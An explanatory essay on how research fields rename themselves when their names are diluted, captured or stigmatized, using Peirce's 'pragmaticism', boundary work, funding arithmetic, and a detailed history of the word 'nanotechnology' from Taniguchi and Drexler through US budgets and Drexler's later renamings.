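# How research fields rename themselves when their key terms are diluted or captured

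## What a field's name does and how it can fail

Research fields change their names, and sometimes the people who coined a name are the first to abandon it. They may do so because others have applied the word to unrelated work, because a sponsor now decides what it means, or because it has become embarrassing. All of this has happened in nanotechnology, in artificial intelligence (AI) and among the researchers who study the dangers and harms of AI. In an older and smaller case from philosophy, the American philosopher Charles Peirce gave up "pragmatism", a word he had introduced, and renamed his own doctrine "pragmaticism" in 1905. He explained in *What Pragmatism Is* (Peirce, 1905) that the new word was "ugly enough to be safe from kidnappers".

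### What happened to "pragmatism"

Peirce began using "pragmatism" in the early 1870s at the Metaphysical Club, a discussion group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to which the psychologist and philosopher William James also belonged. The word stood for the rule that a concept's whole meaning is the set of practical effects its object could conceivably have. Under this rule, calling a diamond hard means that most other substances will not scratch it. Peirce published the rule in 1878 but left the word out. According to Haack's *The Meaning of Pragmatism* (2009), "pragmatism" then meant officious meddling in everyday English, and Peirce did not dare to print it in a new sense.

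William James used the word "pragmatism" publicly in 1898, crediting Charles Peirce but adding that he would take the principle more broadly. The philosopher F. C. S. Schiller then adopted the word for his own doctrine, which he later called humanism. In 1905 Peirce complained that literary journals were abusing the word and that British critics were criticizing it as a poor choice for a meaning he had wanted it to exclude.

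Peirce's remedy came from rules for naming that he had been developing for years. Whoever introduces a concept should supply a word for it, and everyone else should keep the word to that meaning. A technical term should also be unappealing enough that careless writers aren't tempted to borrow it. The ending "-icism" could mark a stricter version of an "-ism". Peirce did not expect such rules to hold well, remarking that probably no philosopher had ever given his doctrine a general name without seeing its meaning widen in use.

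In print, Peirce was gracious about losing the word "pragmatism" and professed satisfaction at its career. But in an unfinished 1909 paper, quoted in *The church of pragmatism* (Houser, 2010), he blamed James and Schiller for making the word imply that truth changes and that people may will themselves to believe. He nevertheless counted himself among the pragmatists in a 1905 letter, where he proposed keeping "pragmatism" as a loose name for "Schiller, James, Dewey, Royce, and the rest of us" and using "pragmaticism" for his narrower doctrine. Houser compares the break to a schism within a church, which seems right.

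Peirce's new word, "pragmaticism", hardly caught on, which is largely why nobody captured it. Peirce went back to "pragmatism" in an article he drafted in 1907. *Pragmaticism among the pragmatists* (Raposa, 2015) argues that the Harvard philosopher Josiah Royce stayed close to Peirce's version, yet Royce called his own position "absolute pragmatism". Dictionary.com now defines *pragmaticism* simply as the philosophy of C. S. Peirce.

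The word "pragmatism" kept spreading. In 1908 the philosopher Arthur Lovejoy counted thirteen doctrines under the name and found them logically independent, so a reader could accept any one and reject the rest. A century later Haack judged that the word had lost its meaning almost beyond recovery. She defends Peirce, and supporters of some of the changes she lists as distortions would call them progress. But Lovejoy, who was not a pragmatist and had no stake in Peirce's version, had found much the same disorder within three years of Peirce's announcement.

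### What a name is for

Peirce treated a name as a label that should fit one idea and no other. Researchers also need names for more practical purposes, not all of which require precision.

One job of a field's name is to settle who belongs. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn supplied the standard term, boundary work, for researchers' efforts to settle what and who counts as part of their field. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), he asked how scientists draw the line in practice and what they gain by it, setting aside the old philosophical question of what makes science unique. They gain a good deal, since schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, and the US National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics.

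Gieryn found that scientists drew the line between science and non-science for different purposes. In Victorian Britain, the physicist John Tyndall wanted more public money and teaching posts for science, but the clergy and engineers stood in his way. He described science as useful and tied to observable fact when arguing against the clergy. He described it as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when arguing against the engineers, whose steam engines and telegraphs the public thought owed little to universities. Tyndall chose whichever description better separated science from the rival he was facing. Gieryn does not accuse him of bad faith, since science fits both descriptions.

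In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists used the title of scientist to keep rivals out. They denied it to phrenologists, who claimed to read a person's character from the bumps on the skull and called themselves scientists. The anatomists won, and George Combe, the leading phrenologist, failed to get the university's chair of logic and could not form a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Some phrenological ideas still entered respectable physiological psychology without Combe, which shows that a group can lose its claim to a name while others go on using part of its work.

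The third case, about independence, concerns a 1982 panel of the US National Academy of Sciences that argued against government controls on publishing research that might help the Soviet military. The panel separated basic science from technology to resist the controls, but stressed how much technology owes to basic science when asking for more money. All three cases concern "science", a word that no scientist is likely to abandon. Gieryn expected disciplines and specialties to behave in the same way but did not test this in that article.

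Funders need names too, because they have to describe what they fund. A minister can defend a budget for "ageing research" more easily than one for a dozen projects in cell biology, nursing and economics. Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, describe how such a phrase takes hold. Scientists who want money watch the political agenda and word their proposals to suit it, while officials look for research they can justify by pointing to a public problem. If a phrase works for both sides, programmes and institutes adopt it, more researchers join, and a struggle starts over which research it covers. Rip and Voß call such a phrase an umbrella term, which in this report means a broad name under which different research programmes and their sponsors can cooperate.

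Their main case is nanotechnology, and their other is sustainability research, which has a messier history. In 1987 a United Nations commission on environment and development promoted "sustainable development" as a goal that environmentalists and industry, and rich and poor countries, could share. Scientists then competed to supply the research under several names, among them "global change research", "earth system science" and "sustainability science". By 2013 none of these names had become standard, but programmes and institutes had formed around them. A grey zone had also developed in which researchers relabelled their work, meaning that they described existing work as sustainability research without changing it, purely to become eligible for money.

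An umbrella term also brings obligations. At first, its promise protects researchers, who can follow their own interests. Later, sponsors ask for the promised results, and the research agenda shifts towards producing them. By then, Rip and Voß argue, researchers cannot escape the term, or can do so only by accepting some loss.

Researchers want a name precise enough to keep outsiders out but loose enough to hold a coalition together, so that an ecologist and an oil company can both join without first agreeing on what the name means. No choice of word removes this tension. Peirce wanted a precise name for himself, but in his letter he was willing to leave the loose one to everybody, himself included.

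### Dilution, capture and stigma

A field's name can fail in different ways. Suppose forty physicists coin the name "quiet materials" for solids whose internal structure cancels sound.

Dilution happens when a term comes to cover so much that it no longer identifies the work it was coined for. Nobody has to plan this, because nobody controls how the term is used. If a field is called "quiet materials", for example, makers of carpets, earplugs and double glazing may start to use the name in their advertising, and engineering departments may rename their acoustics courses to match. A student who searches for the name then finds mostly carpets rather than the original research.

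Capture happens when a more powerful group, such as a funder, company or government, gains control over what a term means in practice. If a navy becomes the field's main sponsor and its call for proposals defines a quiet material as a coating that hides submarines, the physicists who wanted quieter hospital wards no longer qualify. The term may now be more exact than before, so criticizing it as vague would not address the problem.

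A term is stigmatized when failure, ridicule or political hostility makes it a liability, whether or not its meaning has changed. If panels of "quiet material" fall from the ceiling of a concert hall and comedians joke about it, everybody still knows what the phrase refers to, but grant reviewers wince when they see it.

A word can change meaning without failing. Haack distinguishes between a word's meaning being enriched and its being impoverished or fragmented. Peirce's example of enrichment was "lithium". Chemists have learned a great deal about lithium since its discovery in 1818, including its use in batteries, and the word's meaning has grown to include that knowledge while still referring to the same metal. The meaning of "pragmatism" fragmented instead. It is less clear how to tell enrichment from fragmentation in advance. Peirce asked that a term keep its "essence" as its meaning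 grows but, as Haack notes, never explained what that involves.

Peirce's loss of the word "pragmatism" fits dilution better than capture, even though he spoke of kidnappers and James was certainly more influential. No one, including James, ever controlled the word, or Lovejoy could not have found thirteen meanings for it.

### What researchers can do about it

Researchers whose name has failed them have roughly five options, and some groups have tried several in turn.

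- They can keep the name and fight for it. This works best for people with some power over posts and meetings, as the Edinburgh anatomists had. Peirce's rules relied on the good manners of other philosophers.
- They can qualify it, adding a word to recover a narrower meaning. Royce's "absolute pragmatism" is one such qualified name; "molecular nanotechnology" and "AI existential safety" are later ones. The old audience can still find the work. If the trouble is stigma, though, the offending word is still there.
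- They can replace it. That gets rid of the old associations, including the useful ones, and the group has to explain itself from the beginning.
- They can split it into several names, so that each part of a quarrelling field answers only for itself.
- They can retreat to the name of a subfield. A biologist who tires of "ageing research" can go back to "biogerontology", and in doing so gives up the easy reference to an ageing society that helped to justify the budget.

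Actual cases do not fit neatly into one category. Peirce both replaced and split a name when he renamed his own doctrine and kept the old word for the wider family of doctrines.

### The arithmetic of dilution

Dilution of a field's name can bring its originators more money, because their funding depends on the field's total budget as well as their share of it. Suppose they initially receive the field's entire budget of $10 million, and the name then becomes popular enough to raise the budget to $100 million. They receive more than before as long as their share stays above 10%.

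| | Total funding | Originators' share | Originators' money |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $10 million | 100% | $10 million |
| After growth, larger share | $100 million | 20% | $20 million |
| After growth, break-even | $100 million | 10% | $10 million |
| After growth, smaller share | $100 million | 5% | $5 million |

If a field's funding grows tenfold and the originators receive a fifth of it, they have twice as much money as before, even though four-fifths goes to work they may not recognise as part of their field. A twentieth would leave them with half as much as before. They break even when their share is one divided by the growth factor, which is a tenth for tenfold growth and a third for threefold growth. Complaints that "most of the money goes to other people" are therefore weak evidence of financial harm unless they include a figure for the total.

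The same calculation gives a rough test of whether leaving makes financial sense. Suppose the originators would receive all the money raised under a new name and nothing further under the old one. Leaving then pays only if the new name raises more than *s* × *T*. At a 20% share, that means more than 20 million dollars, twice the budget of the entire field when they began. At 5%, it means more than 5 million. A group therefore has the least financial reason to leave while the old name still brings it a lot of money, even if its members dislike the others who use the name.

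The sum treats all funding as equal, but sponsors of a popular field tend to want particular results, so $20 million with conditions may buy less of the original research than $10 million without. It also ignores recruits. If the money doubles while the number of people doing the original work triples, each of them has less. Somebody also has to decide who counts as an originator, which is boundary work again.

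### Crediting an effect to a name

The chapters that follow separate three things a group may gain or lose: funding, credibility and coalition. Funding means the money, posts and equipment that reach the work the group wants done, not money that merely carries the group's label. Credibility is how readily outsiders, such as other scientists, officials and journalists, accept the group's claims as expert. Coalition means which other groups will cooperate with it under the name and which leave. These outcomes can move in opposite directions. For example, a narrower name may win over sceptical colleagues but lose an industrial partner.

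Even when one of these changes after a field is renamed, it is hard to show that the new name contributed, because names seldom change alone. A field tends to take a new name when it has a striking result to announce, when a large sponsor arrives, or when a government changes its priorities, and any of these events could affect its funding and reputation without a new name. In the nanotechnology case that Rip and Voß describe, the label spread together with a presidential funding initiative and promises of an industrial revolution.

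Gieryn's account of Tyndall has the same difficulty. By 1914 public money for civil science in Britain had reached 2 million pounds, an unprecedented 3.6% of civil spending, and Gieryn writes that Tyndall's way of describing science "seems to have improved" its fortunes. Gieryn is right to hedge, because Tyndall had died in 1893 and two decades leave room for many other causes.

Changes in funding can also cause a change of name. Researchers adopt a fashionable name because the money is already there, which makes the name look more powerful than it is. They drop a discredited name when funding is already falling, and if the fall continues, the new name looks useless even though things might have gone worse without it. A before-and-after comparison will therefore tend to overstate the benefit of names adopted in a boom and understate the benefit of names adopted in a slump.

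Peirce's case is small, but the effect of the name is still hard to isolate. He remained obscure in the years after he adopted "pragmaticism", and by Raposa's count, Lovejoy's collected essays on pragmatism mentioned him three times in 286 pages. The ugliness of the word could be to blame, but James and later John Dewey were more accessible writers and would probably have dominated the discussion whatever Peirce called his doctrine. The doctrine was changing too. In 1905 he also withdrew part of what he had said in 1878 about the diamond, and now held that it is hard if it *would* resist scratching, even if nobody ever rubs it. He went back to the popular word for an article in 1907, but two magazines declined it.

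Better evidence exists in some cases. If the money moved before the name changed, the new name cannot have started that movement. Two groups that do similar work under different names can be compared, though only roughly, and experiments on wording can change the label while holding everything else fixed. Researchers' own explanations for changing a name are also valuable, but need some care. Peirce, for example, gave literary journals as his reason in 1905, but in 1909 he gave James and Schiller as the reason.

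## How public funding widened the meaning of nanotechnology

Nanotechnology was Rip and Voß's main example of an umbrella term. Unlike pragmatism, the field had a budget, so there are figures for some of the changes in how the word was used. Eric Drexler, the American engineer most people credit with the word, made it famous but was not the first to use it. A year after his best-known book came out, a British laboratory was using it to mean something else.

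### From precision machining to molecular machines

The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi introduced the term "nano-technology" at a conference on production engineering in Tokyo in 1974. He used it to mean processing semiconductors to a precision of roughly a nanometre, which is a billionth of a metre, or the width of a few atoms. According to the Foresight Institute's *An Overview of Nanotechnology*, he already anticipated working materials "by one atom or one molecule". Engineers who built very precise machinery kept using the word in his sense for some time.

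As a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1970s, Drexler studied what people could build in orbit. He also read molecular biology, which taught him that cells run on molecular machines, and in 1977 he began to imagine artificial molecular machines that could build others. Granqvist and Laurila (2011) trace the idea from there in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, using interviews, newsletters, congressional hearings and press coverage. Drexler published the idea in 1981 as "molecular engineering", lectured on it at MIT as "nanotechnology" in 1984, and presented it to the general public in *Engines of Creation* (1986).

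The book's central device was the assembler, a molecule-sized machine that could put molecules together to order and copy itself. Drexler expected assemblers to bring enormous wealth, lengthen life by repairing human cells, and open space to settlement. He also warned that assemblers that copied themselves without limit could consume everything on Earth and leave a "gray goo" of machines, a disaster he thought regulation might prevent.

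In the same year, Drexler and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute to spread these ideas. Novelists also did a good deal to spread them. Granqvist and Laurila sampled 327 items from US newspapers and business publications between 1986 and 2005, and found that many of those from the 1990s were reviews of science fiction. Foresight's members welcomed the novels as publicity, but most physicists and chemists who had heard of nanotechnology thought it was science fiction and kept away from it.

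Some scientists liked the word because it suggested the next step down from microtechnology. In October 1987, Britain's National Physical Laboratory offered money for nanotechnology projects and defined the field as manufacture and measurement between 0.1 and 100 nanometres. The definition did not require assemblers or self-copying. By March 1990, Foresight was complaining in its newsletter about the "broader, British meaning". From Drexler's point of view, dilution began more than ten years before the large American budgets.

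### A definition that many agencies could share

American physical scientists had a practical reason to adopt the word "nanotechnology" in the 1990s. Congress was moving towards doubling the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) over five years, while funding for physics, chemistry and engineering stayed flat. A science lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that a nanotechnology initiative was one way to get politicians excited about those fields.

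The best-known advocate was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, carbon molecules shaped like footballs. He later acknowledged that Drexler's ideas had drawn him to the subject, and he gave keynote talks at Foresight conferences in 1995 and 1997. In June 1999 he told a congressional hearing that nanotechnology would "revolutionize our industries and our lives". A physicist who remembered the campaign said researchers who wanted the money had been "hyping way beyond Drexler".

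Mihail Roco, an official at the National Science Foundation (NSF), led the campaign inside the government. Roco (2007) gives a proud insider's account in *National Nanotechnology Initiative*. He had started a programme on nanoparticles at the NSF in 1990 and gathered a small group of researchers and officials in 1996 to plan something larger. On 11 March 1999 he had ten minutes at the White House to propose spending half a billion dollars in fiscal year 2001. More than two dozen other topics were competing for priority, and few experts expected his to succeed.

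Neither Congress nor the administration knew what nanotechnology was, so after that meeting a clear definition became urgent. It had to suit departments with very different jobs, from defence to medicine. Roco wanted "a grand coalition" of universities, industry, government and the public, and he thinks that a plan imposed from above might have set scientists against one another. Several professional societies and committees objected that the name "National Nanotechnology Initiative" left out the word "science". The organisers replied that they had chosen a simple name that showed the programme's relevance to society.

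President Clinton announced the initiative at the California Institute of Technology in January 2000. He recalled that the physicist Richard Feynman had asked in a 1959 lecture what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one. Drexler had drawn attention to the neglected lecture in 1981 and presented it as the origin of his own programme, so Clinton was introducing the initiative with a precedent that Drexler had chosen.

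The White House budget office then told agencies what to count as nanotechnology. Its instruction, reprinted in the National Research Council's *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002), covers research at a scale of approximately 1 to 100 nanometres on structures that have "novel properties and functions because of their small or intermediate size". The second condition is needed because, as Roco points out, everything has some structure at that scale. But length is much easier to check than novelty. A chemist who had spent years on catalyst particles 20 nanometres wide could meet both conditions without changing any experiments. Drexler's assemblers would also have met them, but the definition gave his proposal no priority for funding.

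It was unclear whether computer chips counted as nanotechnology. When Roco compared countries' spending, he used a definition that excluded microelectronics and general materials research, yet one of the initiative's early "grand challenges" was to manufacture nanoscale microelectronics at low cost. Agencies had some freedom in what they counted, because the initiative has never had its own budget. Its total is the sum of what each agency reports spending on nanotechnology. An agency can therefore enlarge the initiative by starting new research or by reclassifying some of its existing research as nanotechnology.

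### What the budgets show

The table's figures up to 2006 come from Roco and exclude projects that Congress inserted. The 2013 figure comes from Physics Today's *US nano thrust tilts toward technology transfer* (2013), and the last three come from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026). None of the figures is adjusted for inflation.

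| Fiscal year | US federal nanotechnology spending ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 1997 | 116 |
| 2000 | 270 |
| 2001 (first year of the initiative) | 464 |
| 2002 | 697 |
| 2003 | 862 |
| 2004 | 989 |
| 2005 | 1,100 |
| 2006 | 1,241 |
| 2013 | about 1,700 |
| 2024 | 2,248 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 2,122 |
| 2026 (request) | 1,449 |

The National Research Council asked the officials who ran the initiative how much of its early growth was relabelling. At the time they expected spending to rise by about $140 million in 2002, from $464 million to $605 million. Some of them attributed 25 to 30% of the rise, or $35 million to $42 million, to existing research that agencies had reclassified or reallocated. Without that research, the expected growth for the year falls from 30% to a little over 20%.

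The plan for 2003 looks worse, because at least three-quarters of the proposed $105 million increase had to come from funds that agencies already had. Officials said that only the NSF and the NIH had any new money in their increases, and those two agencies accounted for $24 million of the total rise. Not all of this is relabelling, since an agency that closes one project to open another has changed the research it pays for, but the Council's figures do not separate such changes from relabelling.

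A group's funding is its share multiplied by the total, so whether the originators gained depends on who counts as an originator. By 2006 the total was 4.6 times its 2000 level, so the researchers whose work agencies were already counting in 2000 would have broken even with 22% of it. No published figure gives their share, but the definition suited them so well that it would be surprising if they received less than that. Drexler's group had a share of about zero, so it received almost nothing from the billion-dollar total. It had also received little federal money before 2000, so it had little existing funding to lose.

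Counts of grants, papers and patents cannot reliably distinguish growth in nanotechnology research from wider use of the word. Roco reports that awards in nanoscale science reached about 11% of all NSF awards in 2005, and that nanotechnology's share of papers in leading journals and of US patents also rose, with some delay. He identified all of them by keyword search, so a researcher who added "nano" to an abstract would raise the count even if the research had not changed. The delay is consistent with funding having spread the term, but funded research also takes a few years to be published.

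### Firms that claimed the label and firms that avoided it

Drexler himself complained in 2003 that "work that scientists have been doing for decades is now being relabeled nanotechnology," in remarks that Military.com carried under the heading *"Nano" a Gigantic Label*. The chemist Mark Ratner, who had written a popular introduction to the field, agreed that scientists were dressing up their research with the name.

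The best measurements of this widening come from business. In *Hedging Your Bets* (2013), Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley interviewed 59 executives at 51 firms between 2004 and 2006 about how they described their companies and to whom. They then checked websites, patents and annual reports, and found that 31 of the firms had technology that worked at 1 to 100 nanometres.

Among executives whose firms had the technology, 46% consistently claimed the nanotechnology label. The others avoided it or hedged by using it with some audiences and not with others. Among executives whose firms lacked the technology, 25% claimed the label anyway and another 46% hedged. One chief executive began calling his company a nanotechnology firm after it had made the same kinds of products for fifty years. Another used the word for publicity because "nobody gets excited about chemical technology", but was careful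 how she used it with investors.

Granqvist and colleagues found no statistically significant link between having the technology and using the label. This is weak evidence against a link, because a sample of only 59 people could easily miss a moderate one. They also identified two-thirds of the firms through referrals, and every firm already had some association with nanotechnology, so the percentages do not describe industry at large. An earlier, larger count by Woolley found that only 298 (18%) of the 1,682 firms listed in five nanotechnology directories had the technology.

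While federal spending was still rising, the diluted term had begun to carry a stigma, and some of the firms with the strongest claim to it did not want to use it. One executive thought it would suggest that his company had nothing commercially valuable to sell. Another, whose firm had "nano" in its name, stopped presenting it as a nanotechnology company because so many other firms were describing themselves that way.

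### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley had used some of Drexler's language to promote nanotechnology, but he rejected self-copying machines, and in September 2001 he explained why in *Scientific American*. He objected to the idea of an assembler that builds things by picking up atoms and putting them in place. In a chemical reaction, he argued, the atom being moved also interacts with perhaps a dozen neighbours in a space about a nanometre across. Controlling the reaction would require a manipulator for each of these atoms, and because manipulators are also made of atoms, they would not all fit. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. His second objection, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that a manipulator's atoms would bond to the atom it carried, so the manipulator could not always let go.

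Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in living cells, carry out precise chemistry without gripping every atom. His machines would bring a reactive molecule to a chosen spot, where it would bond through ordinary chemistry. Drexler later called Smalley "the leading critic of what were wrongly said to be my views" in his book *Radical Abundance*, as quoted by FEE, an American free-market foundation.

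*Chemical & Engineering News* printed an exchange between Drexler and Smalley on 1 December 2003. Smalley now granted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked what it could make. He said that known enzymes work in water, and that nobody makes steel or silicon crystals that way. Drexler answered that his factories would use no enzymes or water, only machinery that guided molecules into position. To Smalley, this repeated the original mistake, because simply pushing two molecules together does not make them react as the designer wishes.

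The technical disagreement is over whether mechanical positioning alone can reliably select the wanted reaction and suppress the others across a useful range of materials. Drexler's calculations could make this plausible, but only experiments could settle the question. The National Research Council called for such experiments in 2006.

Smalley ended by accusing Drexler and the people around him of having frightened children. He had read essays by schoolchildren, many of whom believed in self-replicating "nanobots" and worried about them. By then the exchange was plainly boundary work in Gieryn's sense, with a Nobel laureate telling readers whose nanotechnology was science. Granqvist and Laurila treat it as a critical event in pushing the futurists out of the field. Foresight's side had appeared at congressional hearings on nanotechnology since 1992, when Drexler testified before Al Gore,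 but appeared at none of the post-2003 hearings that Granqvist and Laurila examined.

Fear of grey goo gave the initiative's supporters a motive for that exclusion. Roco lists "grey-goo" scenarios among the waves of scepticism that he and his colleagues had to overcome, and recalls advice to be cautious with the media about risks until March 1999. The fear then grew. In April 2000, three months after Clinton's speech, the software entrepreneur Bill Joy warned in *Wired* that self-copying technologies could endanger humanity, and in 2002 Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* depicted a swarm of tiny machines that hunts people. Anyone who promoted nanotechnology with Drexler's promises could expect questions about the catastrophe he had described. If assemblers were impossible, so was that catastrophe, and officials could get on with funding materials research.

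Smalley's motive does not make his argument wrong, and he had chemical reasons for his doubts. Drexler's group also had a stake in the dispute, since nearly everything it hoped for depended on the machines Smalley said could not be built.

### Was the word hijacked?

Adam Keiper, the editor of The New Atlantis, argued Drexler's side in January 2010. He wrote that members of Congress seemed to have had Drexler's kind of nanotechnology in mind when they voted billions for the initiative. He said none of the research money had gone to it, not even to the exploratory experiments the National Research Council had recommended.

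Drexler's followers told a blunter version, in which chemists and materials scientists hijacked money that Drexler's vision had raised, spent it on things like stain-resistant trousers, and then ridiculed him. Richard Jones, a British physicist who works on soft materials, called this account "misleading at almost every point" in *Feynman, Drexler, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2010), a post on his blog, Soft Machines.

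Jones denied that there was a single vision to steal, because Feynman's lecture was a loose collection of ideas about control on a small scale. Physicists and engineers had since turned some of them into chips and lasers without Drexler's help. Jones also thought the story gave Drexler too little credit, since *Engines of Creation* drew heavily on the machinery of living cells, which Feynman had barely mentioned. Finally, he thought the quarrel was parochial, because researchers outside the United States ignored it and, by his estimate, the American share of the world's nanotechnology was only between a quarter and a third. Roco's figures support that estimate, at least for public money. In 2005 the US government spent about $1.2 billion of a worldwide $4.2 billion.

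One could extend Jones's argument to say that governments would have paid for nanoscale science whatever it was called. The science certainly had roots of its own. The historian Patrick McCray, in a passage in the Foresight Institute's *A brief history of nanotechnology*, traces them to investments in physics, chemistry and materials science from the 1950s onward. In 1981, IBM researchers invented a microscope that could show individual atoms, and in 1985, a year before *Engines of Creation* was published, Smalley and his colleagues found fullerenes.

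Government spending on nanotechnology was also growing before the initiative spent anything. Between 1997 and 2000, by Roco's estimates, it rose from $116 million to $270 million a year in the United States, from $120 million to $245 million in Japan, and from $126 million to $200 million in western Europe. These estimates are rough because they apply the American definition to other countries and earlier years, but they make it unlikely that American politicians' excitement about assemblers started the growth.

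Drexler's promises may have increased public funding for nanotechnology. US spending more than quadrupled in the six years after 2000, and nanotechnology was the only new research initiative that the budget office recommended for 2001. Without those promises, lobbyists for physics and chemistry might have had to settle for a less exciting theme and less money. Roco says that about sixty countries announced their own programmes after the American one, so Drexler's promises may also have contributed to some of the spending abroad.

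Taniguchi had used the word "nanotechnology" first, and a British laboratory had redefined it by 1987, so "hijacked" is an odd description of what happened to it. The futurists also did some of the widening themselves. In *Field Expansion and Contraction*, Grodal (2018) followed five communities in nanotechnology from the early 1980s to 2005. She found that the two core communities, futurists and government officials, both began by expanding the field's boundaries to bring in more money and cultural support. Communities on the edge, which identified only weakly with nanotechnology, then pursued their own interests under the name. Foresight had invited eminent chemists to its conferences because their presence made it respectable, and one of those chemists became Drexler's chief opponent.

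However, the complaint is partly true. From 2000, US agencies used the budget office's definition to decide what counted as nanotechnology, and Drexler had no control over it. The term was thus captured when its dilution was already well under way.

### The label after the fashion passed

Physics Today reported that by 2013 fewer researchers were packaging their ideas as "nano" and the scare stories had died down. Defining the field by a size range had let many departments join the initiative, but Thomas Kalil, a White House official who had supported it from the start, said that nanotechnology had become "too broad a category" for close coordination. From 2010 the agencies had been setting up narrower "signature initiatives" in areas such as solar energy, nanoelectronics and sensors.

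Funding continued long after the fashion for nanotechnology had faded, and reported spending was higher in 2024 than in 2013. Part of the increase is due to inflation and part to changes in what agencies count. NASA, for example, now includes work from its science directorate that it did not report in earlier years.

The 2026 supplement, published in April of that year, records a White House request for $1,449 million, 32% less than the estimate for 2025. Funding would fall from $404 million to $131 million at the NSF and from $762 million to $459 million at the NIH, while the Department of War's would grow slightly. Congress decides what the agencies receive.

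Officials now defend nanotechnology mainly by its contributions to fields with more fashionable names, including artificial intelligence, quantum information science and semiconductors. The National Science and Technology Council notes that semiconductor technologies have "long been at the nanoscale" and counts much microelectronics research towards the initiative, although Roco's comparisons had excluded microelectronics. In 2025 a National Academies review panel recommended that Congress reauthorise the programme as the "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure", which would keep the initials, and focus it on shared laboratories and instruments. The agencies were still considering the new name in April 2026.

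## The names Drexler's program took afterwards

Drexler and his colleagues started renaming their programme around 1991. They used the names "molecular nanotechnology", "molecular manufacturing", "zettatechnology" and "atomically precise manufacturing", though their goal changed much less than the name. American officials were considering a new name for their own nanotechnology initiative in 2026.

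### Two names from the early 1990s

The first two names have entries in the glossary of a popular book that Drexler co-wrote in 1991, which the Foresight Institute keeps on its website. "Molecular nanotechnology" there means thorough, inexpensive control of the structure of matter, molecule by molecule. The added word separated Drexler's goal from "bulk technology", in which people handle atoms in huge numbers at once. "Molecular manufacturing" means the method, in which molecular machinery steers chemical reactions by positioning the molecules that take part. It also leaves out "nano" altogether. (Some AI researchers later used "artificial general intelligence" in a similar way, to name their field's original ambition.)

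Drexler had not yet given up the word "nanotechnology", whose entry in the glossary refers the reader to "molecular nanotechnology". The entry for "gray goo" refers the reader to "Star Trek scenario", an attempt to rename the catastrophe as well. The glossary also lists "nanomanufacturing" as another word for molecular manufacturing, but that term later took on a broader meaning too. By 2006 federal agencies were using it for the large-scale production of nanoscale materials and devices of any kind, and planned to spend $47 million on it that year, according to the National Academies' *A Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative*.

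Some sympathisers avoided the word "nanotechnology" because of Drexler's followers. A footnote in *The Autodesk File*, a collection of papers about the software company Autodesk on the website Fourmilab, says that a paper from around 1990 used "molecular engineering" instead because the claims of nanotechnology's partisans had given the word an "odour of flakiness". The footnote adds that "nanotechnology" has since become respectable. By then, though, physicists and chemists were using it for their own work.

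### From nano- to zetta-

In October 2003 Drexler sent a background paper to a working group on nanotechnology at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. In *From Nanotech to Zettatech*, Drexler (2003) argued that the word "nanotechnology" had two reputations. His own vision had made it sound revolutionary and dangerous, while ordinary laboratory research had made it sound like something already happening. People who confused the two could conclude that the dangerous revolution was already under way. Researchers who had no plans to build the machines he envisioned naturally wanted to dissociate themselves from the dangers.

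Drexler conceded that researchers had settled on the broad meaning, and he recommended following them. He argued that this meaning covered any technology with important nanoscale features, including new computer chips, "making broad, simplistic fears absurd". That month he also told the journalist Howard Lovy that "we need to understand that it's being used in a new way", according to Lovy's account on the Foresight Institute's *TNT Weekly* page. But he also told *Wired*, as quoted in Planet Pailly's *Sciency Words* (2019), that researchers who took up the label and redefined it had caused "a tremendous mess for everybody".

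The original vision then needed a new name. Drexler had been using "molecular manufacturing" since the early 1990s, but he now looked for a word based on the number of parts in a product instead of their size. He estimated that a product large enough to see and handle would contain roughly a sextillion (10²¹) distinct, designed parts. The standard prefix for that number is "zetta-", which gave him "zettatechnology". He noted that all the transistors made by then did not add up to a sextillion. His estimate is reasonable for something one can hold, since a sextillion parts averaging 10,000 carbon atoms each would weigh about 200 grams.

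Drexler expected the new word to allay both false fears and "false denials of fears." The public could worry about zettatechnology without also worrying about computer chips. Chemists could truthfully say that they were not doing zettatechnology, and would no longer need to protect their own work by insisting that zettatechnology was impossible.

The new name could ease only fears that came from confusing the two meanings. Anyone who had understood Drexler's warning about self-copying machines would still fear them. He addressed that fear more directly in June 2004 with a paper in the journal *Nanotechnology*, in which he argued that large-scale molecular manufacturing did not require self-replicating machines. The news report *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) adds that he thought the manufacturing machinery could be inherently safe.

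Hardly anyone adopted "zettatechnology". Within a month, Tim Harper and Paul Holister of the consultancy Cientifica called it "the latest label" for Drexler's vision, tying the new word to the old controversy. Lovy reprinted the passage in NanoBot's *Nano's got a brand-new bag* (2003). Nanotechnology Now's *Nanotechnology Glossary V through Z*, a trade reference work, also includes the word and credits the definition to Foresight. By 2019, Planet Pailly, a blog about scientific words, treated it as a word that had not caught on.

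"Zettatechnology" may have failed partly because its glossary definition covered only the finished technology and its products, not the steps towards it. The technology did not yet exist in 2003, so a chemist could not do zettatechnology and a funding agency could not invite proposals for it.

In their July 2004 report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering addressed the confusion by using the plural "nanotechnologies", because small size was the only thing the various activities had in common. A month later, another qualified name for Drexler's goal, "radical nanotechnology", appeared in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*. Even writers who wanted to set his idea apart found it easier to add an adjective to the familiar word.

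### The study that Congress renamed

Supporters of "molecular manufacturing" nearly secured an official study of it. In May 2003 a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives approved a version of the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* that contained a section headed "Study on molecular manufacturing". The section would have required the National Academy of Sciences to complete a review within three years, identifying the main technical barriers and seeking a consensus on whether the technology was feasible. If it was, the reviewers were to estimate when it might reach commercial scale and recommend a research agenda.

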